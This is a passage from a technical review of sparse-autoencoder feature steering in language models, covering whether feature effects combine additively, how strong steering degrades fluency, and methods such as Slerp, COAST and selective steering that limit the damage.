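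The linear function also predicts the joint effect of v₁ + v₂, as the sum of the two separate predictions minus b, so that the constant isn't counted twice. Chalnev and colleagues didn't test this prediction. They fitted the function to single dictionary directions, each scaled to raise the model's loss by the same amount, and mostly steered towards one feature at a time.

If the linear function were accurate, solving it should give the vector v whose effects come closest to raising feature j alone. Vectors they computed this way scored only 0.120 on average. The real effects may not be linear, but the low score could also come from small errors in M, which solving for v can magnify.

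### Two features at right angles and a threshold

Effects can fail to add even when features don't overlap at all. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let h₁ and h₂ be the activation's projections onto them, both initially zero. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

| Features added | Output of the unit | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.125 |
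| d₁ | 0 | 0.125 |
| d₂ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Adding single effects underestimates the joint effect when two features change the output only by crossing a threshold together. Neither feature has any effect when tested alone, so the single effects sum to zero, but the two together raise the output by 0.5. Upper limits make the sum too high instead. If each of two features raises the probability of a refusal from 0 to 0.8, the two together cannot raise it to 1.6, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

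The effects of overlapping features can add exactly. If the output is an *affine* function of the activation h, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum w·h of its entries, then adding c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ changes the output by c₁(w·d₁) + c₂(w·d₂), the sum of their separate effects. This holds even if the two directions are almost identical. Overlap makes it harder to say which feature caused an effect, but effects fail to add because of the non-linear layers that follow.

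The last column of the table gives the additive function with the smallest average squared error over the four cases. In this function, each feature has an effect of 0.25, the average of its effects without the other feature (0) and with it (0.5). The function explains two thirds of the variance in the output, even though testing each feature separately would have shown no effect. A good additive fit to data on combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that someone could have predicted the combinations from single-feature experiments.

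Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched the language model Pythia-160M for features after layer 8 that seemed to depend jointly on a feature from the previous layer and one in the update that layer 8 adds. In 38,125 such combinations, removing the update feature changed the later feature by at least two standard deviations. In 62 per cent of these, neither earlier feature had a decoder cosine of 0.4 or more with the later one. The corresponding share was 19 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the highest-ranked combinations. They suggest that two features can jointly push the activation into the region where the later feature is active, as in the threshold example. But they removed the update feature only at tokens where the other earlier feature was also active, so they can't establish that the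 effect of removing it depended on that other feature.

### Switching sixteen features on and off

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well single effects add up. For each prompt, they took the activation at one layer and token and found the 16 most active SAE features. Each feature contributes fᵢdᵢ to the activation. They kept the contributions of a subset S of these features and subtracted the others. The rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, stayed the same. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a number g(S), such as how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the incorrect one.

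Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them, fitted an additive model with a constant and one coefficient per feature to 256, and tested it on the other 128. The *additivity residual* is the share of the variance in g(S) that the best additive model leaves unexplained. A residual of 0.05 means single effects can account for 95 per cent of the variance. In the threshold example, the residual is one third.

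The residual has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions. The pair effect of features i and j, with the other features held fixed, is

g(both) − g(only i) − g(only j) + g(neither)

and it is zero if the two effects add. In the threshold example it is 0.5. Ma and colleagues prove that if each feature has an independent 50 per cent chance of being in S, the additivity residual is exactly the share of variance due to interactions among two or more features. Each pair contributes its squared average pair effect, divided by 16 times the variance. In the example, this is 0.25/(16 × 0.0469), which is again one third.

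If all later processing were affine over the activations tested, g(S) would be additive, equal to a constant plus the sum of w·(fᵢdᵢ) over the features in S, and the residual would be zero. Ma and colleagues checked this by replacing the model's output with a linear readout of the activation, and the residuals fell below 10⁻¹². A residual clearly above zero is therefore evidence of non-linear processing, not of overlap between features.

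They tested six behaviours in three models. To find out whether the SAE's features matter, they also replaced the 16 contributions on each prompt with 16 random mixtures of them. These *rotations* span the same subspace and have the same sum. Each cell of the table gives the median residual for SAE features, then for rotations.

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
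| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

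The SAE features had lower residuals in all 18 settings, though the difference was negligible for comparing numbers in Mistral. The gap isn't due to larger removals, because removing a random subset of the rotated contributions changes the activation by the same mean squared amount as removing a random subset of the SAE contributions.

A likely explanation is that the later layers respond to each SAE feature fairly separately. The response to a single feature may still be curved, for instance because of a threshold. An experiment that only switches features on and off can't detect the curve, so the feature looks additive. A rotation spreads the feature over all 16 mixtures, where the same curve shows up as an interaction between them. If this explanation is right, the low residuals are good evidence that SAE features are meaningful units, but not that doubling a steering coefficient doubles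 its effect.

Adding a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs improved the predictions further. Average *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values of g(S) on subsets not used for fitting, rose from 0.9782 with single effects to 0.9959 with pairs, and it improved in all 18 settings. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three features, the model did worse than the one with pairs in every setting, so the improvement did not come merely from having more coefficients.

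The main results come from fairly late layers, after which little non-linear processing remains. At the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues compared, the residuals for copying, factual recall and indirect objects ranged from 0.11 to 0.28. They were lower at the latest layers in eight of nine comparisons. Rotations followed the same pattern, so part of the change comes from the number of remaining layers rather than from the SAE. Experimenters often steer in the middle of a model, as Mayne and colleagues did, where residuals may be higher than the lowest ones reported.

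The residual also depends on the size of the change. Halving the amount the researchers removed lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as we would expect if the model is approximately linear for small changes. The residual tended to be larger with more features. For number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, for example, it grew from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

Better reconstruction did not guarantee better additivity. Across six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the additivity residual but was almost unrelated to how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction.

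### Adding sixteen steering directions

Ma and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 features that Cho, Wu and Koshiyama had published in *CorrSteer* (2026). Each feature was at a different layer between 12 and 30 and kept its published steering coefficient. The researchers tested 1,024 of the possible combinations, measuring accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. They fitted their models to half of these combinations.

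The best model with only single effects left a residual of 0.6424, so it explained only about a third of the variance in accuracy. Its rank fidelity was 0.5874. Adding pairwise effects lowered the residual to 0.3891 and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. Summing the effects from 16 separate experiments might do worse than the single-effect model, since that model was fitted using data from 512 combinations.

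Some of the remaining residual of 0.39 is fitting error. By a rough calculation, estimating the pairwise model's 137 coefficients from 512 combinations accounts for about a quarter of it. Within single subjects, adding pairwise terms lowered the residual in only 9 of 14, and in law the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The best possible pairwise model can never do worse than the best additive one, so these increases must come from fitting error.

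The two experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that steering is ten or more times less additive than removing natural contributions.

| | Removing contributions | Adding steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each change | The feature's own activation on that prompt | A fixed published coefficient |
| Location | One layer and one token | 16 layers, with one feature at each |
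| Choice of features | The 16 most active on the prompt | 16 published for MMLU-Pro |
| Outcome | A continuous score on one prompt | Accuracy over 1,400 questions |
| Additivity residual | 0.016 to 0.109 | 0.642 |
| Rank fidelity, single effects | 0.978 on average | 0.587 |
| Rank fidelity, with pairs | 0.996 on average | 0.779 |

In the removal experiment, the model's natural activation is unchanged when all 16 contributions are present, and every other state is missing one or more of them. Steering instead adds to the natural activation. Several additions together can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text, and the later layers may respond differently to them.

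Whether effects add also depends on the outcome measured. Accuracy is less additive than a continuous score because the answer to a question changes only when another option overtakes the leading one. Suppose two features each raise the correct option's score by 60 per cent of what it needs to take the lead. As in the threshold example, neither changes the answer alone, but both together do, even though their effects on the score add perfectly. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps, but not necessarily all.

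The 16 steering directions are also added at different layers, so they never form a single vector. A feature added at layer 12 changes the activations at later layers, so the effects of features added there can depend on it. The effects might be more or less additive if all 16 features were added at one layer. A fairer comparison would remove and add the same features at the same layer and measure the same outcome.

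In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found another sign that the effects of features don't simply add up. They steered models to answer from a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. A standard method selects features whose activations are associated with such answers, sometimes more than 50 in one layer. At layers 30 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, some single features corrected more answers than the whole selection did. If every selected feature helped and the effects added, the whole selection would have corrected more. However, they steered more strongly when they used fewer features, so strength may explain part of the difference.

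They then chose features that many of the other selected features activate. Steering with a set of eight, spread over several layers, worked better than steering with any one of the eight alone. Using more features therefore does not reliably strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Combinations with a meaning of their own

All these experiments assume that features add up within the activation and that interactions arise only in later layers. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, question the assumption itself. Their example is "Starbucks", which is more than a star and a coffee. An ordinary SAE can give the company a feature of its own, or it can represent the name as "star" plus "coffee", which would look the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder:

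x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + terms for triples

The direction dᵢⱼ contributes only when features i and j are both active. The decoder builds all the dᵢⱼ from a small number of shared components, for example 64, to avoid storing a separate vector for every pair.

In GPT-2 Small, the strength of a pair's interaction term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance between features had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they were active together. The interaction terms therefore do not simply reflect which features tend to appear together. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions by how well each matched the concept its two features suggest in combination. It scored 12 per cent of them above 0.9. Examples include "surgery" with "transgender", for gender reassignment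 surgery, and "genetic" with "mod", for genetically modified trees.

The evidence that activations contain such products is weaker. If interactions made up a substantial part of the activations, a decoder that can represent interactions should reconstruct them better. PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in three of 12 combinations of model and SAE type, higher in seven and the same in two. Its features were still better for identifying concepts such as a text's topic or language, by about 8 per cent on average.

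Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 compound concepts. With the directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". Over 324 combinations of prompt and concept, PolySAE's directions improved the rank of the intended word in 71 per cent and worsened it in three cases. They did better than an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

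However, the steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of two directions, without the interaction term dᵢⱼ. The result shows that PolySAE learns useful directions for single features, but not that the interaction terms affect behaviour. Without the separate effects of dᵢ and dⱼ, we also can't tell whether the joint effect was more than their sum.

If PolySAE's account is right, steering with "star" and "coffee" together would not reproduce the activation for "Starbucks", because the sum lacks the pair's own direction. The two features' labels would then be an incomplete description of what the model represents, even before any later layer responds.

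### Effects that a list of features omits

Ma and colleagues compared SAE features with rotated directions in the same subspace. The SAE features gave simpler descriptions of behaviour, but interactions between them still mattered. A set of features can therefore be meaningful without being additive, and good labels, even causally tested ones, don't make it safe to add up the features' effects.

A list of the separate effects of k features omits the effects of their k(k − 1)/2 pairs. There are 120 pairs for 16 features, 190 for 20 and 499,500 for 1,000, not counting groups of three or more. Many pair effects may be close to zero, but the labels for single features don't show which ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* also uses joint steering to argue that these labels are systematically incomplete.

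An experimenter who wants to know what a particular steering vector does can avoid this problem by running the model with the whole vector. The pair effects matter when the experimenter wants to attribute the result to particular features, or to predict the effect of dropping a feature or changing its coefficient. For an intervention with 20 features, removing each one in turn takes 20 more tests and measures how much each matters in the presence of the other 19. Comparing these results with the effects of the features on their own can reveal strong interactions with few tests, though it can't identify the pairs responsible.

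## Experiments that push hard: steering outside the model's normal range

When Ma and colleagues switched off features that were active on a prompt, no feature changed by more than its own activation. Steering has no such limit, and a strong push can take the model well outside the range of activations used to label its features.

### How far a push moves an activation

The simplest measure is the length of the steering vector. If an experimenter adds k unit directions, all with coefficient c and with an average cosine of r between pairs, that length is

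c√(k + k(k − 1)r)

This is c√k for perpendicular directions and ck for identical ones. The table gives the length for c = 1.

| Features k | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 71 | 100 |

With r = 0.1, the push from 100 features is more than three times as long as it would be with perpendicular directions.

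The effect of a steering push depends on its length relative to the activation h it is added to. If the push is perpendicular to h and t times as long, the activation's length grows by a factor of √(1 + t²), and its cosine with the original falls to 1/√(1 + t²). In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a push of length 1,000 made activations in Qwen3 1.7B 1.57 times as long on average and left a cosine of 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. A perpendicular push 1.21 times as long as the activation would have this effect, which implies a typical activation length of about 830. The average length over the prompt was 1,577, probably because a few very long activations raised it. Comparing a steering coefficient with the average length can therefore make a push look milder than it is for most tokens.

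Activations also vary more in some directions than in others. If their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a push of length 3 is 0.3 standard deviations along the first, which is unremarkable, and 3 along the second, which is extreme. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for this. For an activation x it is √((x − a)ᵀC⁻¹(x − a)), where a is the average activation and C is the covariance matrix.

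An activation can be unnatural even if its Mahalanobis distance is small. Suppose feature 1 is on at strength 3 for half of all tokens, and a perpendicular feature 2 is on at strength 3 for the other half. An activation with both features at 1.5 is the average, so its distance is zero, yet the model never produces it. A dense intervention can create many such combinations at once.

### Dose and response

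Researchers noticed early that steering works only within a range. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) that the model's capabilities declined outside a "sweet spot". They also found off-target effects and a mismatch between the contexts that activated a feature and the effects of steering with it.

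Later experiments measured how the decline depends on steering strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added contrastive vectors for 50 behaviours to layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had a language model rate the answers. As the coefficient grew, the trait first became stronger and then weaker, while fluency and relevance fell steadily towards zero. Mean fluency was 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model to play the role. The steering average covers all trials, so it probably includes coefficients that nobody would choose in practice.

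The highest usable coefficient varied between vectors. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples could take larger coefficients before quality collapsed. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well the vector worked (−0.045 over the 50 behaviours), so an experimenter can't use that distance to predict the safe range.

Fluency can drop abruptly as steering gets stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B with vectors computed as the average difference between a fine-tuned copy's activations and the original model's. At strength 1, all 313 answers scored above 50 out of 100 for fluency, with a mean of 94.05. Only 63 did at strength 3, where the mean was 26.43, and only four did at strength 5, where the mean was 4.30. Some strongly steered outputs were little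 more than repeated formatting markers.

These strengths can't be compared with those in single-layer experiments, because Cao and colleagues added vectors at 16 layers at once. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so vectors added at successive layers accumulate. By the calculation above, the sum of 16 vectors of equal length is four times as long as each vector if they are perpendicular and 16 times as long if they are aligned, not counting any changes the vectors cause in the layers' outputs.

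### A formula for the decline

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose an explanation for such curves. They assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. For a vector added with coefficient m ≥ 0, they model the average reliability, or *validity*, as

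D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the coefficient at which the steered activation is closest to the surface, L₊ sets how far it can move from there before validity declines, and p₊ sets how steep the decline is. Negative coefficients have their own three constants.

They then measure two quantities, using one prepared answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model gives either of them. The formulas are

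preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b
utility = β′D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering vector aligns with the concept, and the other constants depend on the model and data. Steering thus affects preference both by moving the activation along the concept and by making it less valid, but it affects utility only through validity.

If m₊ and β are zero, preference grows almost in proportion to m as long as m² is much smaller than L₊. At larger m, the effect peaks at m = √(L₊/(2p₊ − 1)) and then shrinks if p₊ is above ½, levels off if p₊ is exactly ½, and keeps growing if p₊ is below ½. In experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose roughly linearly and then levelled off, while utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on both sides. Fine-tuning the weights and then scaling the change up or down gave similar curves, so the pattern is not limited to steering vectors.

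The formulas fitted the measurements closely, explaining at least 93 per cent of the variance in preference and 97 per cent in utility for steering vectors. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and can produce a rise and fall, a plateau or continued growth. A good fit to a smooth curve is therefore weak evidence for the surface that Xu and colleagues assume but do not measure. The constants also come from data that already include the decline, so the formula doesn't predict where a new vector will fail.

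Their definition of utility is narrow too. It counts only the two prepared answers, so a fluent and relevant answer in different words lowers it. This may also explain why preference levels off while Bas and Novak found that traits fade at high coefficients. A model can still favour one prepared answer over the other even when it would write neither.

### The same length in opposite directions

Adding a vector and subtracting it at the same strength can affect fluency differently. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) amplified and suppressed six personas, including humorous, passionate and sycophantic ones, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For every persona in both models, fluency collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified the trait than when they suppressed it. They suggest that amplifying moves the model far from what it usually writes, while suppressing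 moves it back towards neutral answers.

Common tests did not detect most of the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.5 per cent for every persona except the one that makes things up, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, had no clear relation to fluency. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only modestly, and fluency had already collapsed at lower strengths.

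Suppressing a feature can do more damage than amplifying it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, answers from Gemma 2 2B kept 51 per cent of their usual vocabulary when the researchers strongly amplified one feature, but only 36 per cent when they suppressed it by the same amount. A rule about which direction does more damage may therefore not hold for SAE features, even if it holds for a set of personas.

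### One direction, two voices

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* argues that researchers usually test a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one coefficient, and comparing the result with the label. This covers only one cell of a larger grid, where the columns are steering coefficients and the rows are different pushes: a single feature, several features together, and random directions that change the activation's length and angle as much as the features do.

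The researchers tested a feature in Qwen3 1.7B they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because many of the texts that activated it began with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model eight questions about itself and generated 12 answers to each at five steering coefficients.

| Steering coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard detector | Vocabulary relative to unsteered answers | Answers with little repetition |
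|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

At +500, the share of disclaimers fell by more than half, and the model began to write as a philosopher pondering the nature of thought. If the label described the direction's effect, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers.

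But most of these answers were badly damaged. The standard detector flags a text only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or repeats one character 21 times, so it missed answers that kept repeating whole phrases. The researchers also divided the number of different words by the total number to measure vocabulary, and checked for repeated five-word sequences. By these measures, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact.

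Perplexity under the unsteered model was also misleading. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so their perplexity looks normal, while a fluent answer in an unexpected voice can get a high perplexity. Vocabulary richness is unreliable too, since a jumble of unrelated words would score well. In one later test, the standard detector flagged more than half of the answers even though their vocabulary was richer than usual. No person rated the texts, so even the combined measures only approximate fluency.

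The answers were more fluent in an example from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers suppressed a feature whose label mentioned self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Nothing in the label suggested a collective "we", but at −200 all 36 answers used it, compared with 5.6 per cent of unsteered answers. The vocabulary of the steered answers was 98 per cent as varied as usual, and the standard detector flagged none of them.

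The new voice did not replace the old one, since 61.1 per cent of the answers still contained a disclaimer. The label also matched the direction of the effect. Suppressing the feature lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 per cent, while amplifying it left that share unchanged up to +200 and lowered it only at +400, where the text became repetitive. The paper defines a switch between voices as a reversal in the response while the text stays fluent. Qwen's response reversed, but few of its answers were fluent, and Gemma's response did not reverse within the range where its answers were fluent.

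Part of the mismatch in Qwen may come from a poor label. The researchers gave the four texts that most activated the feature to two fresh instances of a language model. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description is much closer to the contemplative voice at +500.

The frequency of such switches is also unknown. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features using 12,000 generated texts. Their rule flagged one feature, whose steered answers were strings of words separated by commas. The rule could not have detected even the original example, because it requires a fall in the use of the feature's typical vocabulary, which rose in that case. Qwen's text was already repetitive at the coefficients that changed its voice, so the screen was unlikely to find a fluent switch.

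### Three features suppressed together

The second experiment combined the disclaimer feature with features labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The cosines between the three directions were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. The researchers added all three with equal coefficients and ran six prompts 12 times each. Three prompts were introspective, and the others asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

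Suppressing any one of the three features at −500 left the practical answers intact, but suppressing all three at −500 often left the form of an answer without its content. One recipe had a title, a difficulty level and a list of ingredients, but with made-up codes in place of quantities.

By the formula above, three directions with these cosines add up to 1.91 times the length of one, so the joint push was 955 long and the single push was 500. A fair comparison therefore needs a single feature steered at about −1,000. The researchers made this comparison and added 50 random directions at the same strength.

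| Push | Length relative to unsteered | Cosine with unsteered | Answers with placeholder codes | Flagged by the standard detector | Vocabulary relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, −500 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions, −1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

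The joint push produced placeholder codes in 9.7 per cent of answers (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 18.7), compared with 0.25 per cent for random directions (upper end of the interval 0.54). When the researchers read the flagged texts, all seven from the joint push contained real placeholders or invented terms, while most of the six from random directions were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)".

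Four of the seven damaged answers came from the recipe prompt, two from the tyre prompt and one from an introspective prompt. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the interval understates the uncertainty. More importantly, the 72 answers test just one combination of features. The comparison with a single feature is also inconclusive, because the single-feature interval reaches 6 per cent and overlaps with the interval for the joint push.

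The choice of measure also favours the result. The placeholder detector looks for bracketed codes and a particular abbreviation. Both appear in the joint answers, and the detector's patterns seem to be modelled on those answers. The standard detector flagged random directions twice as often as the joint push. All three pushes did considerable damage, and they differ most clearly in the kind of damage they did.

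A further control supports this reading. The researchers built five other sets of three features that were active on practical answers and whose directions added up to nearly the same length. None of the 360 answers produced with these sets contained placeholder codes, but the standard detector flagged between 8.3 and 54.2 per cent of each set's answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the three features are jointly necessary for filling an answer with content, as the paper concludes. The researchers had selected features that were more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. For the philosophy feature, the average difference was about 12. If the SAE's directions have roughly unit length, subtracting 500 pushes the activation far past the point where such a feature is off, to a state that the SAE's non-negative code cannot represent. Clamping all three features to zero would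 test whether the model can write a recipe without them.

### How far the result extends

Matching the lengths of the pushes also changed the result when the researchers amplified the features. At +500, the joint push put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone put it into none of 45. At +1,000, the single feature's push was about as long as the joint push at +500, and it put philosophical vocabulary into 25 of 45 answers. At similar lengths, then, the joint push had this effect 1.6 times as often, and both sets of answers had lost more than 60 per cent of their vocabulary.

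In Gemma, amplifying three almost perpendicular features together damaged practical answers far more than steering along random directions of the same length, 345. The features led to 58.3 per cent of answers being flagged, compared with 1.7 per cent for the random directions. The researchers did not test a single feature at exactly that length, but amplifying one produced no flagged answers at 200 and 38.9 per cent at 400, so length probably explains part of the joint effect.

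The results for Llama 3.1 8B separate the two explanations better. When the researchers suppressed features at matched length, three features together reduced vocabulary to 30 per cent of normal and one alone reduced it to 27 per cent, while random directions reduced it only to 90 per cent. When they amplified features, the combination reduced vocabulary to 42 per cent and the single feature to 79 per cent. The results from all three models thus support the claim that feature directions can do more or different damage than random directions of equal length. There is weaker evidence that a combination does something its members can't do at the same length.

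### What happens to the meaning of a label

When the steering coefficient is small, the model's output changes roughly in proportion to it. As the coefficient grows, the activation passes through regions where later layers respond differently, so steering along one direction can have several effects in turn. A label for what steering does is therefore complete only if it gives the range of coefficients where it applies, and that range may differ between models, layers and kinds of prompt.

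Experimenters who steer with many features at once may have to either weaken each feature or push the model outside its normal range. Suppose a model stays in its normal range for pushes up to length R in any direction. A single feature can then be tested with a coefficient of R. If 20 features are added with equal coefficients, each coefficient can be only about R/4.5 if the features are perpendicular, or R/20 if they are aligned. Labels based on tests at R may not hold at these smaller coefficients. If the experimenter keeps each coefficient at R, the total push is about 4.5 to 20 times the limit.

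Doubling a whole recipe has a similar problem. The features and their proportions stay the same, but the model may switch from one voice to another or from sentences to noise. Effects that nearly add up for small changes may also stop adding up for larger ones, since the additivity residual tended to grow with the size of the change.

The SAE's encoder can decompose unusual inputs incorrectly, as it did with steering vectors, so the features it finds in a steered activation are not a reliable check. In the placeholder experiment, the most noticeable effect was on recipes and tyre instructions, which none of the three labels mentions. A list of the suppressed features correctly records what the experimenter did, but a reader could not predict the result from it.

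### Keeping the push within limits

One remedy is to keep the activation's length fixed and change only its direction. *Spherical linear interpolation*, or Slerp, rotates the activation h towards a target direction d until their cosine reaches a chosen value α. If both have length 1, the result is

αd + √(1 − α²)u

where u is the part of h perpendicular to d, rescaled to length 1. Slerp also changes everything else in the activation. If h starts out perpendicular to d and α is 0.5, the original content shrinks to 87 per cent of its strength. "Raise feature d" is then an incomplete description, because the same operation weakens whatever other features were active.

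Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, extend this approach with a method called COAST. Among all activations x with the required length and cosine, COAST looks for the one that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. The method starts from the Slerp solution and improves it in small steps that preserve both the length and the cosine with d. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two solutions would be identical.

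This quantity penalises movement along directions in which activations are usually large, which limits changes to what the model uses most. It does not measure how unusual the result is. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 and an average of zero, a push of length 3 has a penalty of 900 along the wide direction and 9 along the narrow one. The Mahalanobis distance is instead larger for the push along the narrow direction. COAST may therefore move an activation into directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

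Nguyen and colleagues found correlations stronger than −0.9 between this measure and accuracy on six benchmarks in Qwen 2.5 14B. But the data points came from steering at different strengths, and any measure that grows with strength would probably correlate with accuracy too. The direct comparison with Slerp is more informative, and the two methods performed almost equally well. Across four models, average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and success at changing the target behaviour by at most 2.1. Both methods keep the length fixed, so most of the benefit may come from fixing the length rather than from the weighting.

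The COAST paper also considers building Σ from SAE features, weighted by how strongly each is usually active, but rejects this because it would require a good SAE for every model and layer, and because adding up separate features ignores which ones are active together. COAST therefore needs no dictionary, and its cost function depends only on the activations before and after steering, but it also doesn't describe the change in terms of features. The change x − h generally includes components outside the plane of h and d, and it differs from token to token. Expressing it in features would require a new list for each token, and as usual, many different lists would be possible.

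Other methods steer only some activations. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a linear classifier to tell whether an activation came from an answer with or without a trait. At each token, they project the activation onto the classifier's direction and steer only if the projection ρ is below the decision boundary. One version raises the projection to a fixed target s by adding (s − ρ) times the direction, like a one-sided clamp. Another reflects the projection across the boundary, so activations just below the boundary barely change.

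Tests of uniform and selective steering used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. Both methods restored most of the honesty or compassion, but selective steering caused less repetition in long conversations and usually preserved capabilities better. The exception was honesty steering in Llama with a fixed target, where many neutral tokens fell near or below the boundary. Selective steering moved those tokens too, which reduced the model's capabilities.

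Izawa and colleagues found the three attention heads in one layer of each model that contribute most to the persona. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. Steering only the output of these three heads amplified the traits with less loss of fluency than steering the whole activation.

All of these methods protect fluency or capabilities to some degree, and they may also keep activations closer to the range in which researchers labelled the features. None of the experiments checked whether the methods made a list of features better at predicting the effects. Text can be fluent even when the labels don't predict the effects. At −200, Gemma's answers were almost as varied as normal ones, but the feature's label didn't predict that the model would begin to speak as "we".
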